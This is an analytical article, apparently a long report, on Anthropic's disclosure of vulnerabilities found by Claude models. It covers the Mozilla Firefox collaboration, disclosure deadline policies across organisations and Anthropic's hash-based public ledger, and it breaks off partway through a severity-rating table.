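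One commenter in the thread accused Anthropic of taking credit for a Ghostscript flaw that already had a CVE from 2024. Another user pointed out that Claude had used the old fix to find a second, unpatched flaw.

It is harder to confirm that all 500 were new, and Anthropic couldn't have been certain either. It could remove duplicates from its own findings, but it couldn't check each project's private inbox for earlier reports of the same bug. According to VulnCheck, this happened with an OpenSSL flaw, which Aisle had found and supplied a fix for well before Anthropic reported it. VulnCheck also noticed several bugs in Anthropic's later public ledger whose patches seemed to predate Anthropic's reports. Neither observation shows how many of the February findings were duplicates, but a few probably were.

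The **high-severity** part of the claim has the least support. Of the 40 CVEs that Garrity found, 36 have scores of at least 7.0 out of 10, the usual threshold for "high". They are evidence that Claude could find serious flaws, but not that the February findings were equally serious. Anthropic published no independent ratings for the three named bugs.

People can disagree about a flaw's severity even when it has a score. The old Ghostscript flaw that came up in Goodin's thread scores 7.8, but the security company Snyk labels it "medium". Another participant pointed out that severity is also a poor guide to how many people a flaw affects, since a 10 out of 10 in an obscure hobby project might affect only its author. Anthropic did not say how the 500 were divided between large programs and small libraries.

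Anthropic said it had begun reporting the vulnerabilities but did not say how many it had reported. On the day of the announcement, one Hacker News user asked, "Did they submit 500 patches?" Outsiders could not find the number by searching CVE records, because a private report leaves no public trace until the maintainer acts on it.

Goodin asked people which other projects had received reports. His list at that point was "Ghostscript, OpenSC, lzw, and CGIF". LZW is the compression method CGIF uses, so the list contained only the three projects Anthropic had already named.

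## Firefox, where Mozilla had staff to receive the reports

On 6 March 2026, a month after the February announcement, Anthropic named Firefox as another project that had received its reports. Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in the browser over two weeks, and Mozilla, which develops Firefox, had rated 14 of them high-severity. Both organisations described the work publicly, making it the best-documented disclosure of Opus 4.6's findings.

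Anthropic presents this collaboration as separate from the February findings. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes the 500-plus vulnerabilities as earlier work and calls Firefox a harder test than the software Anthropic had used before, but Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) counts the Firefox reports among the 500. Even if Axios is right, the overlap is small, because by Mozilla's ratings at most 14 of the Firefox bugs would belong in a count of high-severity vulnerabilities.

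### Why Anthropic chose Firefox

In late 2025, the earlier model Claude Opus 4.5 was close to solving every task in CyberGym, a benchmark that tests whether language models can reproduce known vulnerabilities. Anthropic's researchers wanted a harder test, so they collected past Firefox CVEs and asked Claude to find the same flaws in old versions of the browser.

Opus 4.6 found a high percentage of the known flaws. But its training data might have described some of them, so the researchers asked it to look for new ones in the current version of Firefox.

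Logan Graham told Axios that his team chose Firefox because security researchers had examined it for decades and its engineers fuzzed it continuously. Firefox also matters more than most programs because hundreds of millions of people use it to open pages written by strangers.

Claude started with the JavaScript engine, the part of Firefox that runs the code websites send. The researchers could analyse it separately from the rest of the browser, and any website can try to attack it.

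### The first report and Mozilla's reply

After 20 minutes, Claude reported a "use after free" in the JavaScript engine. In this kind of memory corruption, a program frees a piece of memory but later uses it again. If an attacker fills that memory in between, the program may treat the attacker's data as its own.

One Anthropic researcher reproduced the bug in a separate virtual machine running the latest release of Firefox, and two others then checked it. The team filed a report in Bugzilla, Mozilla's bug tracker, describing the bug and proposing a patch that Claude had written and they had validated.

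By the time Anthropic had submitted this bug, Claude had produced 50 more inputs that crashed Firefox. Checking them all by hand would have taken much longer than finding them, and would have delayed the reports.

Mozilla's developers quickly replied that the bug was serious and asked for a call, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *How Anthropic's Claude Helped Mozilla Improve Firefox's Security*. "What else do you have? Send us more," said Brian Grinstead, a Mozilla engineer.

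Anthropic shared a few more bugs that it had validated by hand, and the two teams discussed their processes. Mozilla then encouraged Anthropic to send all its findings in bulk without validating each one, even if it wasn't sure that a crash had anything to do with security.

This was a big change from the February findings, which Anthropic said it had validated before reporting. It moved most of the triage to Mozilla, which was better placed to do it. Ben Asher and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can always miss a detail of a codebase that makes a finding a false alarm. Mozilla's engineers knew the code, and they could test a reported crash by running the input. They also explained which kinds of finding deserved a report, and Anthropic adjusted what it sent.

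Claude eventually scanned nearly 6,000 files of C++ code, and Anthropic submitted 112 unique reports. Over two weeks, that averages eight a day.

The Journal put these two weeks in January, but Anthropic counts the 22 vulnerabilities as February discoveries, so the exact dates are unclear. Mozilla released most of the fixes on 24 February, less than eight weeks after the first report even if the January date is right.

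### What Mozilla made of the 112 reports

In its advisory for Firefox 148, Mozilla (2026) places nine of Claude's 22 CVEs in the JavaScript engine and its support for WebAssembly, another format for code that runs in browsers. The other 13 are in parts of Firefox that handle things like page structure, audio, images and storage.

Mozilla's engineers explained their severity scale in a later post, *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. Applied to Anthropic's reports, it gives these totals:

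| Mozilla's rating | Meaning | Reports | Share of the 112 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Normal use, such as visiting a web page, can trigger the flaw | 14 | 12.5% |
| Moderate | Would be high, but the victim has to take unusual and complex steps | 7 | 6.3% |
| Low | Annoying, but far from harming the user | 1 | 0.9% |
| Not a security flaw | Other bugs, such as ordinary crashes | 90 | 80.4% |

About 20% of the reports therefore became security fixes. This figure doesn't measure how often Claude was right, because Mozilla had asked for crashes that might turn out to be harmless. The 22 vulnerabilities and 90 other bugs add up to 112, which suggests Mozilla accepted every report as a bug of some kind. The 20% also can't be applied to the February findings, because Anthropic's reviewers had already filtered those.

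Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team* explains that some of the less serious findings were assertion failures. An assertion is a check that stops a program when something the programmer assumed turns out to be false. Fuzzers often find similar failures, but Claude also found classes of logic error that Firefox's fuzzers had missed. Mozilla fixed most of the 90 less serious bugs as well, though someone still had to work out that they weren't urgent.

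The share may have risen slightly since. Mozilla credited Anthropic's researchers with six more CVEs on 24 March and three in April. Neither organisation says whether any of these nine came from the original 112 reports. If they all did, the share would be 28%.

Claude's share of Mozilla's security fixes was also smaller than its share of the CVEs. The 22 CVEs made up 43% of the 51 in the Firefox 148 advisory, but Mozilla gave each of Anthropic's vulnerabilities a separate number, while at the time it grouped many bugs found by its own staff under a few shared ones. Mozilla's engineers later counted 60 to 70 security bugs fixed in February, which would make Claude's share about a third.

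The 14 high-severity or critical Firefox bugs that Claude found in two weeks are still a lot for one reporter. Mozilla patched 73 such bugs in all of 2025, or about 12 every two months.

### How serious the Firefox bugs were

The Firefox bugs have severity ratings from the software's maintainers, unlike the three bugs that Anthropic named in February. The ratings are deliberately cautious. Mozilla usually rates a bug high when it causes a dangerous kind of crash, such as a use after free, without building an attack to test whether the bug is exploitable. Of Claude's 22 CVEs, 13 involve a use after free.

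Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to exploit the vulnerabilities Anthropic had reported, by using them to read and write a file on the target computer. After several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000 in total, the model succeeded with two of the vulnerabilities.

Both exploits worked only in a test environment where Anthropic had removed some of the browser's defences. The most important of these was the sandbox, which confines the code that handles a website so that an attacker who takes it over can't reach the rest of the computer. Grinstead told Axios that an attacker would have had to combine the flaws with others, and that even one high-severity vulnerability "is not enough to hack Firefox".

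A model's failure to exploit a bug doesn't prove that a skilled attacker would fail too, though some Slashdot readers concluded that the whole exercise was hype. Mozilla avoids testing bugs this way partly because it could wrongly dismiss a dangerous flaw, and partly because its engineers would rather spend the time fixing bugs. The results do show that "high-severity" meant a flaw worth fixing urgently, not a working attack on Firefox users.

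### From usable reports to a release

Mozilla's engineers told Anthropic that detailed proofs of concept, minimal test cases and candidate patches had helped them trust the reports. A minimal test case contains only what is needed to trigger the bug, so an engineer has less to read when looking for the cause. A candidate patch points to the code that the reporter believes is at fault.

In its own account, Mozilla puts most weight on the test cases, which let its security team quickly verify and reproduce each issue. It contrasts them with the false alarms that have made open-source projects sceptical of AI-assisted reports.

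The patches seem to have been more useful as explanations than as finished code. In a footnote, Ben Asher and colleagues say that Mozilla patched the vulnerabilities independently. This division of work is sensible because Mozilla's engineers have to maintain the code and are more likely to notice if a change breaks something else.

While the security team reproduced the bugs, browser engineers began committing fixes within hours. As more reports came in, Mozilla brought in several engineering teams to validate findings and write patches. Grinstead called the reports "a large influx" and told Axios that Mozilla had mobilised "as sort of an incident response". Companies normally use incident response when they are under attack or a service has failed.

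Firefox 148, released on 24 February, fixed all 22 vulnerabilities and most of the other bugs. Mozilla published its advisory the same day, with only a short description of each flaw. It keeps the detailed reports private for longer, usually several months, to protect people who are slow to update.

Anthropic waited until 6 March to announce the collaboration. Firefox users could therefore install the fixes before Anthropic publicised the flaws, unlike users of OpenSC or Ghostscript in February. But the gap was only ten days, a third of what Google Project Zero allows, and Anthropic's post directed readers to an account of how Claude had built one of the exploits. The short wait was less risky than it would be for most open-source software, because Firefox normally updates itself.

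Mozilla then built its own bug-finding system, which used Opus 4.6 at first and later Claude Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview found 271 of the vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 150 in April 2026. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs from all sources that month, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025, and more than 100 people contributed code. In November, Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) wrote in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that Mozilla was still using frontier models to find and fix bugs. They added that it now publishes a separate advisory for each bug, so recent CVE counts aren't comparable with earlier ones.

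### Which of Mozilla's advantages a volunteer project lacks

The biggest difference is paid staff. Mozilla had security engineers to reproduce the bugs and specialists who knew the affected parts of the browser. It could tell them to put other work aside, which a volunteer who maintains a library in the evenings can't do with a day job. *The zero-days are numbered*, which Mozilla published after the much larger Mythos Preview effort, warned other teams that they might need to "reprioritize everything else".

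If the 112 reports took an average of four hours each to reproduce, rate, fix and test (an invented figure), the total would be 448 hours. Ten full-time engineers could finish in a little over a week, while one volunteer with five free hours a week would need about 90 weeks.

A small project can find a substitute for Mozilla's bug tracker more easily than for its severity scale, which took more experience to develop. Bugzilla lets Mozilla restrict a security report to the people working on it, and GitHub offers small projects a private inbox for the same purpose. Because Mozilla had already defined high, moderate and low severity, its engineers could sort a large batch of reports without arguing over each bug. A small project that rarely receives security reports may have no written scale, so the maintainer has to settle each rating with the reporter.

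Firefox also has frequent releases, so its users don't face the kind of wait for a finished fix that OpenSC's did.

Agreeing on the pace in advance takes no extra resources, and any project could do it. Anthropic sent Mozilla one carefully checked report, and Mozilla then chose to receive the rest in bulk. A volunteer maintainer could just as reasonably ask for one report a week. But sending 112 reports at that rate would take more than two years, and anyone else who found the unreported flaws in the meantime could exploit them.

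## Disclosure deadlines, from 90 days to 30

In their post of 5 February 2026, Carlini and colleagues warned that 90-day disclosure windows might not hold up against the speed and volume of bugs that language models find. Speed is a reason to shorten the deadline, and volume is a reason to lengthen it. If somebody else's model will soon find the same flaw, keeping it secret for three months does users little good. But maintainers who suddenly have 50 reports to deal with instead of two need more time.

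Anthropic kept a 90-day window for reports it made in 2026. For reports from 1 January 2027 onward, it will give maintainers 30 days to fix the most serious flaws and 45 days to fix the rest. To manage the volume of reports, Anthropic has promised to seek agreement with a project's maintainers on a pace before sending them a large batch of reports.

### The March policy

Anthropic appears to have started sending these reports without a public policy for them. It sent the CGIF report on 19 January, and Carlini and colleagues wrote on 5 February that reporting was under way. They called 90-day windows the industry standard but did not say which deadline applied to their own reports.

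Anthropic published its first disclosure policy on 6 March, the day of the Firefox announcement, according to SC Media's *Mozilla fixes 22 Firefox vulnerabilities discovered by Anthropic’s Claude AI*. That was 29 days after the February announcement and 46 days after the CGIF report, and by then Mozilla had received all 112 reports about Firefox. Ben Asher and colleagues wrote that Anthropic was following industry norms "for the time being" and might have to adjust as models improved.

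A volunteer maintainer who received a report in February could not look up when Anthropic planned to publish or what it would do if nobody answered, though Anthropic may have told maintainers its deadline privately. OpenAI had already put such rules in writing in its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, dated 22 September 2025. OpenAI's systems had also found zero-days before that date, according to its *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure*.

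Under the March policy, Anthropic aimed to publish details after 90 days or once a patch came out, whichever was sooner. A maintainer who was making progress could get 14 more days. If attackers were already using the flaw, the deadline was seven days. If a maintainer stayed silent for 30 days, Anthropic aimed to bring in an outside coordinator. After a patch, it would usually wait 45 days before publishing full technical details.

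A report sent on 5 February 2026 under the 90-day limit therefore had a deadline of 6 May, or 20 May with an extension. Anthropic now treats all disclosures from before 2027 under its earlier timelines, which would include the February findings. But the February post would have broken the 45-day rule. CGIF's developers fixed their bug on 19 January, so the 45-day wait after the fix would have lasted until 5 March, four weeks after Carlini and colleagues described the bug publicly.

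The policy was also hard to interpret. In June, Garrity pointed out in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that Anthropic seemed to contradict itself by promising both to share details as soon as a patch came out and to wait 45 days after a patch. The two statements are compatible if Anthropic meant to publish a short notice first and the full technical account later. It did roughly that with a flaw that Claude Mythos Preview found in the encryption library wolfSSL. By May the flaw was patched and Anthropic had described what an attacker could do with it, but had not published the technical details, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic*. The revised policy repeats both statements with new numbers, and Anthropic still doesn't explain which details it would share first.

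### The 2027 deadlines

Anthropic announced the shorter windows on 16 November 2026 in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*. The full rules are in its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*. The table shows how they would apply to a high-severity flaw that Anthropic reports on 1 February 2027.

| What happens after the report | Date under the March policy | Date under the 2027 policy |
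|---|---|---|
| The maintainer doesn't reply, so Anthropic turns to a coordinator | 3 March | 16 February |
| Nobody fixes the flaw, so Anthropic publishes it | 2 May | 3 March |
| The maintainer gets an extension but still has no fix when it ends | 16 May | 17 March |
| The maintainer releases a patch on 21 February, and Anthropic later publishes full technical details | 7 April | 23 March |

Maintainers who don't reply lose the most time. Under the March policy, Anthropic would not have started looking for outside help until 3 March, the day it can publish the flaw under the 2027 policy. The coordinator now has 15 days instead of 60 to reach somebody who can fix the code, which is very little time if the project's only maintainer is on holiday or has stopped reading the security inbox.

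Severity now also affects the deadline. A flaw rated medium has a 45-day window, so the report in the table would be due on 18 March instead of 3 March. When Anthropic and a maintainer disagree about the rating, Anthropic says it will generally accept the maintainer's view, which gives a busy maintainer a reason to argue for "medium". If the maintainer doesn't reply, Anthropic's rating presumably stands.

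Anthropic also does not say what counts as an available patch. It says the 30-day wait gives users time to install the fix, which suggests the wait should start when a fixed version is released. But OpenSC's fix was in its public code by 5 February 2026, and the fixed version was not released until 31 March. If Anthropic counted from the code change, even the old 45-day wait would have ended before most users had a fixed version to install.

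For a flaw that attackers are already using, the window is still seven days, with up to seven more if the maintainer is working on a fix and asks for time. These limits apply however the maintainer rates the flaw. Anthropic will agree on a separate timeline with the vendor when a fix is hard to deploy, as in critical infrastructure, or requires a change to a technical standard. If the same mistake affects many projects at once, Anthropic aims to give all their maintainers the information they need before it publishes.

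These deadlines are targets, and Anthropic has missed them before. In June, Garrity counted ten findings that had passed the 90-day mark without publication. In November, Anthropic said it still had overdue reports of high- and critical-severity flaws, but did not say how many or which models had found the flaws. It gave the maintainers of the affected projects another 30 days. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, pointed out that these flaws had already passed a 90-day deadline, while the new one is 30 days.

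Any February findings among them are long overdue. A report from 5 February was 194 days past its original deadline when Anthropic made the announcement. Waiting was probably better for users than publishing unfixed flaws, but it has given maintainers little reason to believe the published dates. The shorter window will change behaviour only if Anthropic starts keeping to its deadlines.

### What Anthropic promises about its reports

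Anthropic says that each report "generally" reflects a finding that a human security researcher has reviewed and confirmed, but there are many exceptions. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings from its Claude models. It sent 3,225 of them (63%) straight to maintainers and had outside security firms check the rest first. It warns that the 3,225 may include false alarms. Some maintainers, such as Mozilla, had asked for unchecked findings, and Anthropic's own staff may have reviewed others. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the 3,225 had no human review.

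The new deadlines don't apply to AI-discovered findings that no human has reviewed. The main example is OSS Scanner, a service Anthropic launched in October that scans projects whose maintainers sign up for it. Zorz noted that Anthropic did not say which deadline those findings follow. If Anthropic continues to send most reports directly, and people have reviewed only some of them, the 30- and 45-day deadlines could cover a minority of the reports maintainers receive.

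Anthropic also promises to label reports that come from AI-powered discovery. When Anthropic has the source code and its tools produce a possible patch, it includes the patch, says where the patch came from and offers to help the maintainer turn it into a production-quality fix. A maintainer on a 30-day deadline may have a draft patch to start from, but still has to check it.

Anthropic says it won't send a project a large volume of findings without first contacting the maintainer to try to agree on a sustainable pace. This promise could make more difference than any of the deadlines. If Anthropic reported ten high-severity flaws on the same day, all ten would be due 30 days later. If it reported one a week, the last would be due 93 days after the first report, and the maintainer would never face more than five deadlines at once.

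Anthropic doesn't say what counts as a large volume, or what it will do if it and a maintainer can't agree. It can report flaws under active attack immediately, whatever pace the maintainer has chosen.

### How other organisations set their deadlines

Google Project Zero, whose 90-day rule had become the best-known standard, changed its policy three days before Anthropic's announcement. Under the new approach, which Silvanovich (2026) calls "Full X" in *Policy and Disclosure*, Project Zero publishes a flaw a set number of days after reporting it, whether or not the developer has fixed it. The deadline is 90 days for now, but drops to 60 on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028.

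This removes the extra 30 days that Project Zero used to allow after a fix. In an example from Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, a developer who released a patch on day 83 could expect publication on day 113. Now Project Zero would publish on day 90, leaving users a week to update. It has also ended the 14-day grace period for developers who narrowly miss the deadline.

The other organisations differ in how long they wait before disclosure and how flexible they are. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets a 45-day deadline, whether or not the vulnerability has been patched, though the centre will negotiate another date when necessary. VulnCheck's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets 120 days and rules out extensions. OpenAI does not commit to a timetable and usually publishes only with the maintainer's explicit consent.

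| Organisation | Normal window | If a patch comes out early | When a report from 1 February 2027 falls due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30 days for high and critical severity, 45 for the rest | Full details usually follow 30 days after the patch | 3 March or 18 March |
| CERT/CC | 45 days | The date stays the same | 18 March |
| Google Project Zero | 90 days, falling to 60 and then 30 | The date stays the same | 2 May |
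| VulnCheck | 120 days | VulnCheck treats the flaw as public | 1 June |
| OpenAI | None | OpenAI still usually waits for consent | No fixed date |

The Project Zero deadline depends heavily on which reporting date is chosen. If the new window applies to reports made from 2 February, the deadline for a flaw reported that day is 3 April, four weeks earlier than for one reported the day before.

Disclosure windows shorter than 90 days date back to at least October 2000, when CERT/CC announced a 45-day rule that would take effect within a week (CERT/CC, 2000). A 30-day window would be new as the normal limit for organisations that use AI to find flaws in large numbers.

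Anthropic and Project Zero have reacted to those numbers differently. Silvanovich writes that Project Zero now finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it once found a few a year. Agreeing with a developer on whether a bug is fixed often takes several messages, so the team wants rules that both sides can automate. Anthropic has kept rules that require negotiation over extensions, severity ratings and pace. That gives a volunteer with a good reason for delay a better chance of being heard, but somebody at Anthropic has to consider each case, and the disclosure date is harder to predict.

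Silvanovich and Anthropic also disagree about whether severity should affect the deadline. Silvanovich argues that it should not, because severity changes how much harm a flaw could do, not how likely attackers are to find it. That is a good argument if the deadline's only purpose is to limit the time attackers have to find a flaw. Anthropic's approach makes more sense if maintainers can't fix everything in a month and have to choose what to fix first.

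OpenAI's policy is the easiest on volunteers because it sets no deadline. But it leaves users dependent on the maintainer's diligence or on OpenAI's judgement. OpenAI may publish without consent if it cannot reach the maintainer, if the maintainer hasn't acted with appropriate diligence, or if attackers are using the flaw. Before Project Zero existed, Google's researchers worked without deadlines, and fixes were often slow.

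The two policies also differ in when users learn about an unfixed flaw. In July 2025, Willis (2025) announced a trial in which Project Zero would publish the affected product's name and the deadline's expiry date within about a week of each report. Anthropic keeps the project's name secret until the disclosure window closes. A small project with one maintainer might prefer this, because attackers would know where to look if it were named.

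A maintainer could receive reports from several of these organisations at once and have to follow a different schedule for each. On 25 June 2026, about 20 founding members, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, launched Akrites, according to the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026). Akrites is meant to give critical open-source projects a shared security response team and a standard approach to coordinated disclosure. None of the three companies' policies mentions it.

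### The case for a shorter window

Anthropic gives two reasons for the shorter deadline. Models can help write fixes, so maintainers should need less time. Once one model finds a bug, another is also increasingly likely to find it, so a reporter can no longer expect it to stay private for months. Anthropic says it is seeing more of these rediscoveries but gives no figures.

Some outside evidence suggests that this happens. For example, Aisle found an OpenSSL flaw before Anthropic did, and Garrity noticed ledger entries whose patches appear to be older than the reports. But these cases involve people who reported or fixed the flaws, so they don't show how often criminals find a flaw during the disclosure window.

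Silvanovich goes further, arguing that language models have made it quicker to both find and exploit vulnerabilities, so a flaw reported today puts users at much greater immediate risk than one reported a year ago. Models can also work backward from a patch to the flaw it fixes. She thinks it is reasonable, though imperfect, to assume that attackers can exploit a flaw as soon as they see its patch.

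That assumption is why Project Zero stopped waiting 30 days after a patch to publish details. If attackers can already work out the flaw, withholding the details mostly keeps defenders uninformed and creates a false sense of secrecy. Anthropic agrees with part of this. Its *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* tells security teams that the time between a patch and a working exploit is shrinking. Yet the company still plans to wait 30 days before publishing full technical details.

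Waiting probably helps against less capable attackers, who might not bother to study an obscure code change but would copy a published description of the flaw. It helps less with a well-known program such as Firefox, where attackers have good reason to examine every security fix. The right waiting period may therefore depend on the project, but neither organisation adjusts for this in its normal rule.

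Someone else could also rediscover a flaw before it is reported, and the deadlines don't cover that period. Anthropic acknowledges that it and its partners have confirmed many bugs that they haven't yet had the capacity to report. A flaw could wait in that queue for three months before its 30-day window starts. If other people's models are likely to find it, they could do so just as easily during those three months.

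In a job advertisement that was online by May 2026, Anthropic wrote that older disclosure rules were written on the assumption that a researcher might find one serious vulnerability every few weeks, whereas Claude could produce hundreds of findings from a single codebase in a day. That difference is a good reason to improve triage and control the pace of disclosure, but it doesn't justify giving each maintainer less time.

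### The case against, and how maintainers would cope

CERT/CC argues against a 30-day limit. It says even 45 days can be tough for a large organisation, and that a shorter deadline "won't realistically help the problem". It adds that announcing a flaw needlessly may not serve public safety unless attackers are already exploiting it. CERT/CC doesn't discuss AI, so it doesn't address the claim that others will soon find the same bugs. But its point about the work involved applies even more strongly to volunteers than to large organisations.

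The companies that receive the most reports from Project Zero had similar concerns when the team consulted them. According to Silvanovich, they mainly objected that suddenly shortening the deadline would expose users to unfixed flaws while developers were still improving their processes. They also feared that engineers would fix bugs that were about to be published before more severe bugs that had no deadline, and that some developers who couldn't meet the deadline might stop trying.

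Silvanovich partly accepted this, so the reduction was spread over more than 13 months. Anthropic gave maintainers about six weeks' notice before cutting its deadline for serious flaws from 90 days to 30 in one step. Its reports will probably cover many more small projects than Project Zero's, so it had at least as much reason to phase in the change.

Whether the shorter window protects users depends largely on how often attackers independently find a reported flaw and how many maintainers would work faster to meet the new deadline. Neither Anthropic nor Silvanovich gives these figures. To illustrate how much they matter, suppose that 100 flaws would each normally take 60 days to fix, and that attackers have a 20% chance of finding any given flaw in that time.

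- With a 90-day window, attackers find about 20 of the flaws before a fix exists.
- With a 30-day window, every maintainer who finishes in 30 days reduces the chance for that flaw to about 11%. But if a maintainer still needs 60 days, the flaw becomes public halfway through.

At least 90 of the 100 maintainers would have to speed up for attackers to learn of fewer unfixed flaws than before. If attackers had an 80% chance of finding each flaw in 60 days, 45 maintainers would be enough. The example leaves out extensions and the fact that publication lets users protect themselves without a patch, for instance by switching off the affected feature. Even so, the shorter window is clearly better only if rediscovery is very common or maintainers are very responsive.

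In May, Anthropic said that flaws are harder to fix than to find and called this a major challenge for cybersecurity, Help Net Security reported. A company facing a deadline can move engineers from other work, but a volunteer has no more time than before to check a patch, even if a model wrote it.

The limits apply to open-source maintainers as well as companies, though the headline of Shepherd (2026), *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, mentions only companies. Anthropic does not give unpaid projects a longer window. A volunteer who needs more time would have to rely on the 14-day extension, an agreed pace or one of the policy's broader exceptions.

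Maintainers have said little publicly about the change. The objections that Silvanovich reports came from the organisations that receive the most Project Zero reports, which she doesn't name. Those objections are poor evidence of what someone who maintains a small library alone thinks. A shortage of complaints in the first few weeks doesn't mean that such maintainers accept the change, since the new deadlines won't affect any of their reports until January.

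Anthropic concedes that shorter timelines may put more pressure on maintainers. It offers eligible maintainers six months of free Claude Ultra, which could help them write and test fixes. It also invites maintainers of critical projects to apply for OSS Scanner, although that would give them more reports to check.

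## The public ledger and how many reported bugs were fixed

Anthropic first published totals for reports sent and bugs fixed on 22 May 2026, 15 weeks after the February announcement. *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report, linked to a dashboard of these totals and a ledger of individual findings. By Anthropic's count, maintainers had fixed 6% of the reported findings by that date and 12% by 2 November. The November totals combine findings from several Claude models, and nobody outside Anthropic can tell how many of the 500 February findings they include.

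### How a hash commits Anthropic to a finding

Anthropic uses the ledger to show that it holds a finding without revealing the flaw to attackers. Each entry starts as a cryptographic hash, a fixed-length code computed from a file. Anyone with the file can recompute the code, but nobody can work backward from the code to the file. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different code.

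Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) sets out the procedure:

1. Anthropic writes up the finding in a structured text file. The file names the project and the version and location of the faulty code. It also contains the discovery time, a technical description, steps to reproduce the failure, severity ratings from Claude and any outside firm that checked the finding, and a separate hash of the proof of concept. Anything Anthropic doesn't know yet stays blank.
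2. Anthropic computes a hash of the file with a standard function, SHA-3-512, and adds it to the ledger. Until Anthropic has told the maintainer, the public sees only the hash and a date.
3. After sending the report, Anthropic adds its status, the severity ratings and the discovery date. The project's name stays hidden.
4. When the disclosure window closes, Anthropic reveals the project and the type of bug, and publishes a card that includes the original file. Readers can compute the file's hash and compare it with the one in the ledger.

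A match proves that Anthropic had written exactly this file by the time the hash was public. Anthropic therefore can't improve a vague finding after a maintainer explains what the bug was, or hide a rating that proved too high. For example, an outside firm lowered the rating of a bug in GDAL, a library for geographic data, from critical to high. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-QPYFFTMS · osgeo/gdal* (2026) gives both ratings because the hashed file contains the original.

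The hash is weaker evidence of when Anthropic found something. In May, Anthropic wrote that the hash would prove a finding's commitment date. By November, it warned that the date comes from its own records and can be earlier than the day it computed the hash. To prove that a hash existed on a particular day, a reader needs a copy of the ledger saved that day.

A matching hash is not evidence that the flaw is real or that the maintainer received a report. The file, as Anthropic describes it, also doesn't name the model that found the bug, so Anthropic could later change which model it credits and the hash would still match.

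In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) called the data in the May progress report "fishy" and objected to Anthropic withholding details and asking for trust. The ledger had been open for over two weeks by then, but Garrity found only 27 fixed findings in it. Sceptics could not check the other hashes until Anthropic published the files.

### The totals in May and November

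A candidate is a possible vulnerability that a model has flagged and nobody has checked. Anthropic pays six outside security firms to check some candidates. The firms triage each candidate they receive and write a report for the maintainer if the bug is real. Other candidates go to maintainers without this check.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
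| Judged valid | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported after an outside check | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported without an outside check | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| **Total reported** | **1,596** | **5,087** |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 (91% of reports) | 3,635 (71%) |
| Patched | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |

The patched share understates how often maintainers fix real bugs. Some of the unchecked reports may be false alarms, which need no patch. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the 629 patches came from checked reports. If they all did, maintainers had fixed 34% of the checked findings.

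Maintainers had also received most of the reports since May, so many had not had long to respond. But even if all 629 patches were for the 1,596 findings that Anthropic had reported by 22 May, about 61% of those findings would still have had no known fix 164 days later, well past the 90-day deadline. The true share could be somewhat lower, because Anthropic misses some patches and later removed duplicates from its totals.

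The backlog of confirmed but unreported bugs appears to have grown. In May, the firms had judged 1,259 more findings valid than Anthropic had reported through them. By November, the difference was 4,147. Some of these bugs may already have been known or been reported to maintainers another way.

In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) described the company as "bottlenecked on our human capacity" to validate findings. Between the two dashboard dates, its models added an average of 91 candidates a day, while the number of reports grew by 21 a day. In June, Garrity estimated that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to get through the candidates it had then. By November there were 32,879 unreported candidates, about 11,500 more than in May, though many may be false or duplicates.

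Anthropic defines "patched upstream" in two slightly different ways. On the dashboard, it means a maintainer has created and released a fix. In the glossary, it means a patch has "landed" after the report, which could describe a code change that no release includes yet. OpenSC released its fix for the `strcat` bug almost two months after the patch landed. Neither definition requires users to have installed the fix.

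### What the outside firms confirmed

Anthropic calculates a "true positive rate" of 94.2% from the 6,009 valid findings. A finding counts as a true positive if the firm decides that the bug is real, even if somebody else had already reported it or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it, for instance because attackers can't normally reach the faulty code. Anthropic says it relies on the firms' verdicts because maintainers give theirs only after receiving a report. It calls the number of patches a more reliable but slower measure of impact.

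The firms have reviewed only 17% of the candidates, and Anthropic prioritises findings that look critical or high-severity. The rate is therefore a poor guide to the rest, including the 3,225 findings that maintainers received without an outside check.

In May, Anthropic nevertheless used the reviews to forecast how many of Claude's candidates would prove to be serious vulnerabilities. Claude had rated 6,202 candidates as high or critical in severity, and reviewers had assessed 1,752 of them. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real, but confirmed only 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical. Applying that second percentage to all 6,202 gives about 3,870, which Anthropic rounded to "nearly 3,900". The forecast assumes that the unreviewed candidates would be confirmed at the same rate as the reviewed ones.

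The true positive rate later rose, and Anthropic has not explained why. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) gives the totals for 26 August as 5,008 reviewed and 4,576 valid, or 91.4%. By 2 November, the number reviewed had risen by 1,368 and the number valid by 1,433. Each new review can add at most one valid finding, so Anthropic must also have changed how it counted at least 65 older findings. It may have had good reasons, such as late verdicts, but the increase doesn't simply show that Claude's findings got better.

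Anthropic also compares Claude's severity ratings with the firms' ratings for 1,868 findings:

| Claude's rating | Firm: critical | Firm: high | Firm: medium | Firm: low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 170 | 110 | 8 | 14 |
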